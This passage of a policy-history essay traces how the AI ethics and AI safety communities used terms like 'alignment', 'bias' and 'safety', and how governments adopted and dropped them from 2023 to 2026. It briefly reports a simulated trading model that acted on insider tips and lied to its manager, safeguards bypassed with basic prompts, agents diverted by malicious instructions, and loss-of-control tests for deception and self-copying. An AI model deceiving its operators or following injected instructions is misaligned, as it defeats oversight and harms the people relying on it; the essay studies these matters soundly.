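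The new meaning also changed who would accept the label. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger recalls a researcher who said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. He also notes that racial and gender bias were major targets of early alignment work on language models. The safety community had adopted "alignment" for its most distinctive problem, but the term now covered some of the ethics community's oldest concerns as well.

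Jessica Dai, a machine learning researcher, made a related criticism from outside the safety community in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. She argued that alignment "often turns into product development in disguise". OpenAI and Anthropic might sincerely want to prevent catastrophe, but they also had to sell chatbots, and preference training suited that purpose almost perfectly. Companies had long asked focus groups to make similar choices between versions of a product. Dai considered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness reasonable qualities for a chatbot, but thought it much harder to specify values that would prevent a disaster.

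She also doubts that the training does much to remove stereotypes. A reward model learns what a harmless answer sounds like, so a language model may learn to sound harmless while keeping its stereotypes. Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. One named her Mei Ling and the other Mei Chen, and both described her as shy, studious and diligent. Two answers are only anecdotal evidence, but Hofmann and colleagues later found much stronger evidence of the same kind.

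Ouyang and colleagues admitted that their alignment work did not directly address problems that would arise only with superhuman systems. But they argued that real products showed them which techniques worked, and that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems relied on RLHF. A method can make money and also reduce risk, as car brakes do, and Dai accepts that companies might manage both. Her argument is strongest against treating commercial success as evidence of reduced risk, because customers' satisfaction with a chatbot reveals very little about how a far more capable system would behave.

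Other critics still used the older meaning of "alignment". Snoswell (2023), in *What is 'AI alignment'?*, said that alignment research tends to focus on hypothetical future systems and so misses "concrete AI safety issues like bias, misuse and labour exploitation". Snoswell, who studies AI accountability in Australia, also objected to technologists deciding which values count. Another critic complained that same year that alignment was too close to current products, and both had a point because they were using the same name for different work.

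### The same words, different evidence

Other terms besides "alignment" now appeared in both communities' writing. The table gives typical uses, but many researchers use the terms differently.

| Term | Meaning in AI ethics | Evidence in AI ethics | Meaning in AI safety | Evidence in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Fit with people's values, which raises the question of whose | Who supplied the preferences, and who settled disagreements | A system that pursues the intended goals, even when nobody is watching | Behaviour in tests, signs of goals inside the model, arguments about future systems |
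| Harm | Injury to people or groups, including unequal treatment and demeaning portrayals | Incidents, testimony, records of outcomes | Damage a system could do, especially on a large scale | Tests of dangerous abilities, worked-out scenarios |
| Bias | Unfair disadvantage for a social group | Gaps in treatment or error rates between groups | Often any systematic error, such as raters' taste for flattery | Gaps between what training rewards and what developers want |
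| Transparency and interpretability | Openness about data, uses and reasons for decisions | Published documents, explanations a person can challenge | Understanding of the computations inside a model | Experiments that change part of a model and correctly predict the effect |
| Accountability and oversight | Institutions that must answer for what they do | Named people in charge, working complaints procedures, penalties | People's ability to check and correct a system | Trials in which supervisors catch errors or sabotage |
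| Audit and evaluation | An outsider's check against a law or standard | Records of real use, company documents | A test of what a model can do or tends to do | Scores on tasks, often before release |
| Red teaming | A search for abusive or discriminatory output, ideally with affected people | Examples of bad output and whom it hurts | An attempt to get dangerous help or expose hidden behaviour | Successful attacks and the effort they took |
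| Robustness | Good performance for all groups and in real settings | Results for each group, language or place | Good performance on unfamiliar or hostile inputs | Results under changed conditions or attack |

Some of these pairs are close enough for people to share their work. In the 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues say that opaque models make it harder for victims of discrimination to seek redress, and that researchers need interpretability to measure fairness properly. But a rejected applicant needs a reason she can dispute, and a diagram of a model's internal computations wouldn't give her one. A company's written explanation wouldn't reassure an alignment researcher who suspects the model behaves differently under observation.

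"Accountability" and "oversight" differ more in meaning, although both seem to mean that somebody is in charge. Oversight in the safety sense is people's control of a machine, while accountability concerns whether people outside an institution can control it. A company could supervise its model perfectly and still not answer to anyone for how it used the model.

"Audit" and "evaluation" often differ in scope. Weidinger and colleagues (2023) treat evaluation as measuring a system's performance or effects, and say it can be part of a wider audit that also examines how a company is run. They want outsiders to keep some tests secret from developers, who could otherwise train a model to pass them. This problem should be familiar to both auditors of hiring systems and alignment researchers.

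Red teaming comes closest to being a shared practice. Anthropic's workers could try to get a model to produce insults and help with a robbery in the same conversation. But Weidinger and colleagues point out that the results show two different things, what a system can produce and how hard it would be for a malicious person to make it do so. A single vile answer may be enough to establish a representational harm, whereas someone worried about weapons would also want to know whether the answer was correct and hard to find elsewhere.

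People can reach opposite verdicts on the same model depending on which of the two meanings of "robustness" they use. Weidinger and colleagues cite the example of Javanese, which has more than 80 million speakers but little labelled training data. A model could resist every known attack and still serve Javanese speakers badly.

### One case in both vocabularies

A study of dialect shows how much the two vocabularies can share. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested twelve language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for prejudice against speakers of African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. They released the paper in March as *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, and *Nature* published it that August as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

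They adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. A model might receive a sentence beginning "I be so happy when I wake up" and, separately, the same sentence in standard English. It had to predict what each version's writer was like, without being told the writer's race. If it gave "lazy" a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, only the dialect could explain the difference. The researchers also used pairs of texts with different meanings, since speakers of different dialects often discuss different things, and got similar results.

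When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top five adjectives included "passionate", "intelligent" and "brilliant". When they gave it only text in African American English, without mentioning race, the top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The hidden stereotypes in the models they tested were more negative than any that researchers had recorded from Americans, and most closely resembled those from a 1933 study. A general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling could not adequately explain them.

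The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for them more often in hypothetical murder trials. Larger models were no better. Training with human feedback made the open stereotypes more positive but left the hidden ones in place, so the gap between the two grew.

An ethics researcher would call the adjectives a representational harm, and the job matches an allocational harm if an employer used them. Removing names and any mention of race from applications wouldn't help, because the models respond to the writing. But the decisions in the study were hypothetical. A hiring auditor would want to know whether applicants' own words reach the model, perhaps in the transcript of a recorded interview, and would then compare selection rates by race and ask who was responsible for the difference.

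An alignment researcher would probably start with the training, which had improved the models' behaviour when they were asked directly about race but not when race was only implied. Krueger would call this an assurance problem, since anyone who tested the models only with direct questions would have thought they were fixed. Hofmann and colleagues write that feedback teaches models to "conceal" their racism, which sounds like the deception that alignment researchers fear, but the experiments don't show any intention to conceal. The results would look the same if training had changed only the answers to direct questions about race.

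That might happen because the preference formula compares two answers to the same prompt, while discrimination often appears only when someone compares answers to different prompts. Suppose a model suggests work as a cleaner to a person who writes in one dialect and work as a teacher to an equally qualified person who writes in another. A rater who sees only the first person's conversation may find the suggestion reasonable. Weidinger and colleagues described this kind of problem in 2021 with the example of a story generator that never invents a female villain. No single story is offensive, so a reader has to see many of them to notice the pattern.

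In this case the two communities could use the same test but would draw different conclusions from it. The auditor would want employers to stop using the model until somebody had shown that it treated applicants equally. The alignment researcher would also ask what other behaviour the training had failed to change, including behaviour unrelated to race.

The newest model in the study was GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced with more capable models, so the results can't show whether the leading models of 2026 judge speakers of African American English the same way. But neither larger size nor training with human feedback removed the prejudice in the study, so there is little reason to assume that more of either has removed it since.

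## How governments joined the two vocabularies, 2023 to 2024

Once a single chatbot could raise both communities' concerns, officials who wanted rules for chatbots had to address both. Between July 2023 and May 2024 they put the two vocabularies into the same agreements, often on the same page. But a word in a preamble commits the signatories to very little, and only some of these words came with a duty or a new institution.

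### Two lists for companies

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sorts them under safety, security and trust. The first promise, under "Safety", is to red-team major new models, with significant attention to:

- biological, chemical and radiological weapons
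- cyberattacks
- models that use tools or control physical systems
- models that copy themselves
- societal risks, "such as bias and discrimination"

Alignment researchers had worried about machines that copy themselves, and ethics researchers about discrimination. Companies were now supposed to test for both before a release. Elsewhere in the document, the White House was less consistent, putting discrimination under "trust" in the introduction and in two later promises, to report on models' fairness and to prioritize research on avoiding bias.

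The clause on scope matters more than the headings because it limited the promises about particular models to generative ones more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model already released. The companies therefore hadn't promised to test GPT-4 for bias, and the testing promise didn't cover software that only ranked CVs. Discrimination now counted as a safety problem, but only in the kind of product that most worried the safety community.

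The companies also agreed to adopt shared standards for "frontier AI safety". The White House gave NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which came out of work on responsible AI and compliance, as an example. The accompanying White House fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), treats safety as one part of responsibility, presenting the whole package as a step towards "responsible AI".

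On 30 October the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a voluntary code for the same kind of company. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out eleven actions. The first action includes another list of risks to test for, which begins with weapons and cyberattacks and includes bias in its fifth item. The G7 added nuclear weapons, models that train other models, threats to human rights, and events that could set off a chain reaction affecting an entire city.

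The code's research priorities are quite different from its testing list. Under the code, companies should work on "AI safety, security, trustworthiness", but the examples are democratic values, human rights, the protection of children, privacy, intellectual property, bias and misinformation. Weapons and loss of control are not among them. The research list seems to reflect the ethics community's concerns, while the testing list seems closer to the safety community's.

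The G7 code's firmest language covers present harms as well as security. The code says organisations should not release systems that undermine democratic values, are particularly harmful to individuals or communities, or facilitate terrorism, and it calls such systems "not acceptable". But each organisation decides whether its own system fits that description, and the G7 governments promised only to develop ways of monitoring compliance.

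### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed a much longer document on the same day. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) begins by contrasting "responsible AI use" with irresponsible use, which could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation. Its first principle is that AI must be safe and secure, and its fourth concerns equity and civil rights.

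Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, treats safety in this order as a boundary object, the kind of flexible shared idea that Star and Griesemer described in their museum study. In Wang's reading, safety seems to cover civil rights, disruption to jobs, biosecurity and the monitoring of foreign developers. This fits the order's title and principles, but the vocabularies separate again in the sections that assign tasks. Section 4, on safety and security, is mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, while section 7, on equity and civil rights, covers courts, benefits, hiring and housing.

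The sections also apply to different groups. Section 4 required companies to tell the government about their work on any potential "dual-use foundation model", which the order defined as a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The last, which had particularly worried alignment researchers for years, was now part of an official definition.

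Until officials settled on better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would need 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the threshold for an ordinary model. A small model trained to screen job applicants would fall far below that threshold.

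The order's definition of red teaming was broader than its reporting requirement. It defined red teaming as a search for flaws such as "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and unforeseen behaviour, which covered the concerns of both communities. But until NIST wrote guidance, companies had to report only results concerning biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication, and had no clear duty to report discriminatory outputs.

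The civil rights duties fell mainly on federal agencies. The Attorney General had to report on AI in criminal justice, including the risk scores that ProPublica had investigated. The Secretary of Labor had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when hiring with AI. The White House budget office had to set minimum practices for government systems that affected people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, these were to include checks for unequal effects and human review of adverse decisions.

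The duties on agencies went further than those on AI companies in one respect. Agencies were supposed to reduce the discrimination they found, whereas companies had to describe their test results but could release a model whatever the results were. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### "Safety" on whose terms?

By then the British government had invited ministers, executives and researchers to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit's purpose was to find next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI". Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the time, so the organisers had left out most of the software that ethics researchers study.

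The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, the former White House science adviser, anticipated this difficulty in a July 2023 editorial in *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?" They observed that companies were funding technical safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They thought the technical agenda was inadequate even for the dangers of advanced AI, because a system's danger depends on who builds it, who uses it and what institutions surround it. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, in which no group of experts would decide alone which risks count and whose values a machine should follow.

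That argument doesn't require ranking present harms above catastrophe. A model that obeyed its developer perfectly could still give the developer a great deal of power over everyone else, and better alignment would make that problem worse. Snoswell made a related point that month, objecting that talk of alignment presents AI companies as guardians against rogue machines when they build the machines themselves.

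More than 100 organisations and individuals criticised the summit in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023) quotes the letter in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, organised it with two digital rights groups, and Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed it, among others. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" that was too concerned with remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".

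The signatories gave examples of harm "in the here and now": an algorithm that fires someone, a lender who judges people by their postcode, and discredited predictive policing. To make AI "truly safe", they wrote, governments would have to deal with these problems, and doing so would lay the foundations for managing future risks. They were trying to widen the term "safety" rather than reject it, whereas Crawford in 2016 had mostly wanted people to discuss a different subject.

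Another group of organisations gave some support to the complaint about the guest list, noting in AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* that only a small subset of the civil society groups working on AI had received invitations. The government said in a written statement to UK Parliament that it had gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations beforehand. Both accounts can be true, since the government could have consulted groups that it didn't invite.

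Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, took up the dispute in London on the summit's opening day. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged what people called the existential threats of AI, such as huge cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons. She then described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, the family of a father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and democracies flooded with disinformation.

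Harris used these cases to argue that the definition of AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", meaning threats to humanity as a whole and to individuals, communities and institutions. Wang reads her as asking "safety for whom?" and so contesting the summit's emphasis.

Harris stretched two terms, and the case for each is different. "AI safety" already had a broad sense, and her definition is close to the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini later defended. "Existential" had a narrower sense. Losing a healthcare plan can destroy a person's life, but it doesn't threaten humanity as a whole, and if "existential" covers both, people need another name for threats to humanity. Harris's rhetoric was shrewd, because it raised the standing of present harms without dismissing the larger ones. But even the larger threats she described were attacks by people using AI. She didn't mention a machine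 escaping its makers' control, the idea with which the safety community had begun.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration together with the European Union. The first paragraph of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) affirms that people should design and use AI safely, which includes making it "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". Those three adjectives were common in the earlier lists of principles.

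The second paragraph mentions housing, employment, education, health and justice, where AI systems were already in use. The third says AI poses significant risks in those areas and lists what "needs to be addressed", including fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy, human rights and the reduction of bias. Almost every item could have come from the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed in 2019. Safety is just one item on the list, between regulation and human oversight.

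The fourth paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration uses "safety" in a different sense. It states that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It expresses special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warns of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This is the AI safety community's vocabulary, including the idea of intent alignment, and both the United States and China accepted it. The declaration stops short of using "existential" and "extinction", which the Center for AI Safety's statement had made famous five months earlier.

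The declaration also uses different verbs for the two groups of issues. The signatories "welcome" the efforts of others on fairness and the rest, and affirm that these issues are critically important and urgent. They call understanding the frontier risks "especially urgent" and resolve to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on them. They also make a general promise to work together on trustworthy and responsible AI through existing international bodies, but the declaration's only agenda is for "addressing frontier AI risk". That agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies to match, with tests, metrics and public-sector expertise. The signatories also promise to support an international research network on "frontier AI safety", and they look forward to meeting again in 2024.

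Even the meaning of "accountability" shifts, from a general concern about AI in people's lives in the third paragraph to something narrower further down, where the signatories encourage companies to be accountable for their plans to measure and reduce "potentially harmful capabilities". That kind of accountability does nothing for a rejected job applicant, however well a company provides it. The UK government's announcement went further in this direction, summing up the agreement as a "shared understanding of the opportunities and risks posed by frontier AI" (UK government, 2023).

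None of the declaration was binding, including the part on frontier AI, so the fairness passage can't be dismissed as decoration just because it had no legal force. Other bodies were also already working on discrimination. The European Union was finishing an AI Act with enforceable rules for hiring software, and the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. Far less law covered frontier risks, so a meeting focused on them could have been filling a gap. But calling a meeting on one set of risks the AI Safety Summit made it look as though governments had decided what safety was.

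### Two safety institutes

That same week, Britain and the United States each put the word "safety" in the name of a government institute. Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and Harris announced an American institute of the same name in her speech.

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | The science and technology ministry | NIST, the standards agency |
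| Stated purpose | To "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI | To put NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into practice |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests for misuse and loss of control | Guidelines, benchmarks and red teaming |
| Societal harms | One of four areas for testing | Technical guidance for regulators, including on discrimination |
| Power over companies | None, and no role in decisions to release models | None of its own |

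The British mandate leaned towards the safety community. The minister's foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, quoted I. J. Good, whose idea of self-improving machines had inspired Yudkowsky, as saying that it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously. The planned tests for loss of control covered whether AI systems could deceive their operators, copy themselves, resist human intervention or help build more powerful AI. But the plan also covered psychological harm, loss of privacy, "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination", and testers were to build on the work of groups such as Responsible AI UK.

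The American institute started with compliance, since its job was to apply an existing framework, but the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) mentions "dangerous capabilities" first. The next sentence lists discrimination, along with watermarks and privacy, among the subjects on which the institute would advise regulators. By May 2024 the institute covered the whole spectrum of risks, including those to "national security, public safety, and individual rights", according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

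Ethics researchers had some chance to influence how American officials understood AI safety. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advised the president, held a session on the subject in March 2024. NAIAC's *Findings Recommendations AI Safety* (2024) cites a statement by Deborah Raji, who had audited face analysis software with Joy Buolamwini. It also records that several speakers described AI as a "sociotechnical system", using the same word as Lazar and Nelson.

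### What the institutes tested

The UK AI Safety Institute tested for both kinds of harm early on. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes demonstrations for the summit. In one, a partner organisation used a language model to run a simulated stock trader. Although the model had information that insider trading was illegal, it acted on an inside tip 70% of the time when under pressure to save the company, and it often lied about this to its manager. In a separate study, people got round models' safeguards immediately with basic prompts. The institute's own staff found that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

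Another of its studies could have appeared at FAccT. The researchers invented teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities, and had a language model give them career advice as a friend. They kept a teenager's interests the same and changed only the sex or the parents' jobs. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

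The institute called this "allocative" bias because the advice could affect what a person later earned. The term is close to "allocational harm", which Weidinger and colleagues, drawing on ethics research, had distinguished from representational harm. The test's design also detects a kind of discrimination that preference training tends to miss. The test used a staged situation, and the institute said it wanted later studies to reflect more realistic use.

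It also said that those studies would focus on psychological effects and on how AI influences people's beliefs. Discrimination, which the founding document had named among the priorities, was already getting less attention. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. According to NIST, they examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and whether its safeguards worked. For OpenAI's o1, NIST lists the same three areas of ability, and neither list includes bias.

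This looks like the kind of gap between a stated and an operative definition of safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe, but there are other possible reasons for it. The institutes had limited time with each model, and the British government had argued from the start that only governments could run national security tests, which depend on secret knowledge. University researchers can measure biased career advice without it. The British institute, which the government renamed the UK AI Security Institute in February 2025, also continued its social research. Looking back on its first year, it still counted "impacts on society" among the subjects of its tests. The joint tests show what the institutes put first when access was scarce, which was narrower than their stated definition of safety.

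### Seoul and the scientific report

The name spread further at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. As the summit opened, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published the US institute's strategy and announced a global network of AI safety institutes, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

In the Seoul Declaration, ten countries and the European Union described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. Inclusivity here largely meant sharing AI's benefits and closing gaps between countries, a different concern from bias in a hiring tool. A day later, a larger group of ministers called for protection against the "full spectrum" of AI risks, a phrase Harris had used the previous November. But their examples for severe-risk thresholds were help with chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight.

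Sixteen companies signed a separate set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which restated most of the White House promises more briefly. The promise to test for weapons, self-copying and discrimination became one to test for "severe and novel threats". A short item on societal risk research remained, but it didn't mention bias. The new promises were stronger but concerned only severe risks, and no company made a comparable promise about discrimination. Each company would publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

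The governments at Bletchley had also commissioned a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the report would summarise existing research on advanced AI and make no policy recommendations. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025.

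The 2025 edition sorts risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use includes deepfakes, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable answers, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI and include lost jobs, market concentration, damage to the environment, and threats to privacy and copyright. The edition's definition of safety includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", which *AI Safety vs. AI Security* mildly criticizes.

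Putting bias and loss of control under the same heading merges the two subjects more thoroughly than the summit texts did. The Bletchley signatories had placed them in neighbouring paragraphs, while this grouping rests on a shared feature, that in both cases a system does harm nobody intended. It has the same weakness as *Concrete Problems*, though, because discrimination isn't always a malfunction.

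The second edition, published in February 2026, keeps the three categories but covers fewer topics. It concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities, which brings it closer to the summit's original subject. The malicious use category is much the same as before. Malfunctions now cover reliability and loss of control, and systemic risks cover effects on jobs and human autonomy. Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment no longer have their own sections.

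### Why the words came together

Chatbots partly explain why governments joined the two vocabularies. One model could give biased answers and help with a weapon, and the same red team could look for both, so it made sense for the White House to list these risks together. Nobody would have drawn up such a list for COMPAS. But chatbots don't explain why the executive order also covered bail, tenant screening and benefits, where the software was often older and simpler.

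Diplomatic compromise best explains why the Bletchley Declaration combined the two vocabularies. Its signatories ranged from Rwanda to the United States and acknowledged that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances". Passages on development and the digital divide gave poorer countries a reason to sign, and the passage on rights and fairness connected the text to work that many governments had already endorsed at the OECD and elsewhere. The compromise needn't have been cynical, but it suggests that a phrase's presence in the declaration is weak evidence that all the signatories cared about it.

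Coalition building better explains the American executive order, which didn't need foreign signatures. The vice president met the heads of AI companies in May 2023 and leaders of consumer, labour and civil rights groups in July. The order addresses concerns of all these groups. On the day of her speech, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, said they had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest, with workers, rights and accountability among their priorities. The administration would have struggled to attract that support if it had spoken only of bioweapons.

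*AI Safety vs. AI Security* suggests that the seriousness of the most extreme risks also helped make "AI safety" the umbrella term. This seems true of the summit. A prime minister can call world leaders together more easily over a possible catastrophe than over impact ratios, and once "safety" was in the meeting's title, campaigners who wanted attention for other harms had good reason to describe them as safety problems.

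The evidence in the texts best supports the explanation that officials copied earlier wording. Both the White House and the G7 wrote of systems that can "lower barriers to entry" for weapons development, of cyber capabilities that might also have "useful defensive applications", and of models that "self-replicate". The G7's promises on watermarks and insider threats also closely follow the American wording. The administration had said in July that it wanted its commitments to support the G7's work, and it had consulted 20 governments about them. Once one list included both bias and self-replication, later drafters could reuse it without any new agreement between the two communities.

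Lobbying is the hardest explanation to assess. The civil-society letter accused companies of shaping the rules, and the companies did have a direct part in shaping their own promises. *Politico* reported in late 2023 that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding advisers in Congress and federal agencies, and that RAND, a research organisation with grants from the same donor, had helped with the executive order. If this influence worked, it would help explain why the order's reporting duty covers weapons and self-replication. It wouldn't explain why fairness stayed in the documents, which more likely reflects pressure from responsible AI advocates.

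## How governments replaced and revived the word safety, 2025 to 2026

Official documents had covered fairness and loss of control together for less than two years when the politics changed. In the first half of 2025, the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of the institutes they had announced around the Bletchley summit. The White House revived the word with a much narrower meaning in late 2026, after several AI models had got into computer systems they were not supposed to enter.

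### The Paris summit

Summit hosts had begun to drop the word "safety" before politicians attacked it. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, South Korea an "AI Seoul Summit" in 2024, and France an "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025. JD Vance, the American vice president, rejected the original title in his speech there. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, but about "AI opportunity". The Spectator's transcript, *Read*, includes his remark that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech as a fresh start for international AI policy.

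Vance mainly attacked regulation, which he said could cripple the industry if it became "excessive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative news site, reports that he also blamed excessive caution for "ideological censorship" and cited the EU's Digital Services Act. That law governs how online platforms handle illegal content and similar risks, so the "safety" he was attacking was more about content moderation than bioweapons or runaway machines. But he said this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

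About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the summit's closing statement, which called for AI to be ethical, inclusive, safe and secure, among other things. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government complained that the text did not adequately address national security, and three days after the summit it put "security" in its institute's name.

### Britain's new name

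Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich on 14 February. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but will concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fortune (2025) took the exclusion to cover disinformation too. The announcement doesn't mention disinformation, although "freedom of speech" may have referred to it.

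In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That was mostly true of its tests on new models. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) also says the institute originally aimed to address weapons and loss of control, among other risks. But the founding plan had also covered bias, which the institute had since given less attention, so the new name brought its stated job closer to the work it was already doing.

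The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, whose first subjects included AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The British government was now using the word "security" for part of the work that "trust and safety" moderators had done for years.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the parliamentary committee on science and technology, to explain where the work on bias would go. His ministry would handle it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a funding competition for ways to reduce discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance. Neither is an obvious substitute for testing the newest models before release, which few outsiders can do. The Independent reported some experts' reaction under the headline *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

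Kyle's letter also mentions possible risks "from the models themselves", with no malicious person involved. The institute kept working on these risks, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. The institute's research agenda that year also included AI's influence on people's beliefs and behaviour, so it had not given up social questions altogether.

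### The American institute

In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent a revised agreement to outside organisations working with the US AI Safety Institute. According to *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It added "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness" as a priority.

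This was a change to a list of skills, and it did not forbid anyone to study fairness or safety. Still, officials removed the favourite terms of both communities in one edit. This suggests that people who disliked both vocabularies saw the two communities as one field, a question researchers had argued over for years.

The edit also gave "bias" a third meaning, besides the ones it had in ethics and in safety research. "Ideological bias" means a political slant in a model's answers, which the Trump administration mostly suspected of being left-wing. Smith objects to treating bias research as ideology. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio without a political view, though the choice of measure is less neutral, as the COMPAS dispute showed. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reports that by April the directive on ideological bias had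 begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

On 3 June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) contains the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. In it, Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security", then promised that commercial AI would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory".

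The new center kept much of the old one's work. It stayed inside NIST, and it would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would continue evaluating safety. But its task list omits discrimination, which the old institute was supposed to advise regulators about. The list doesn't mention loss of control either, although "such as" indicates that the named risks are only examples. The new tasks include looking for backdoors in adversaries' models and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

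CAISI applied the new priorities in its evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published that September. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Two months earlier, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework, but the government still tested for misinformation that favoured an adversary.

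Changes in funding and staff are harder to trace than changes of name. The American institute's director left in February 2025, and Reuters reported that none of its staff would join the American delegation in Paris. Fortune discussed reported layoffs that might gut the institute, which would have mattered far more than renaming it. The institute survived and in 2026 signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. Microsoft signed a similar but broader agreement with the British institute.

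### The international network and the New Delhi summit

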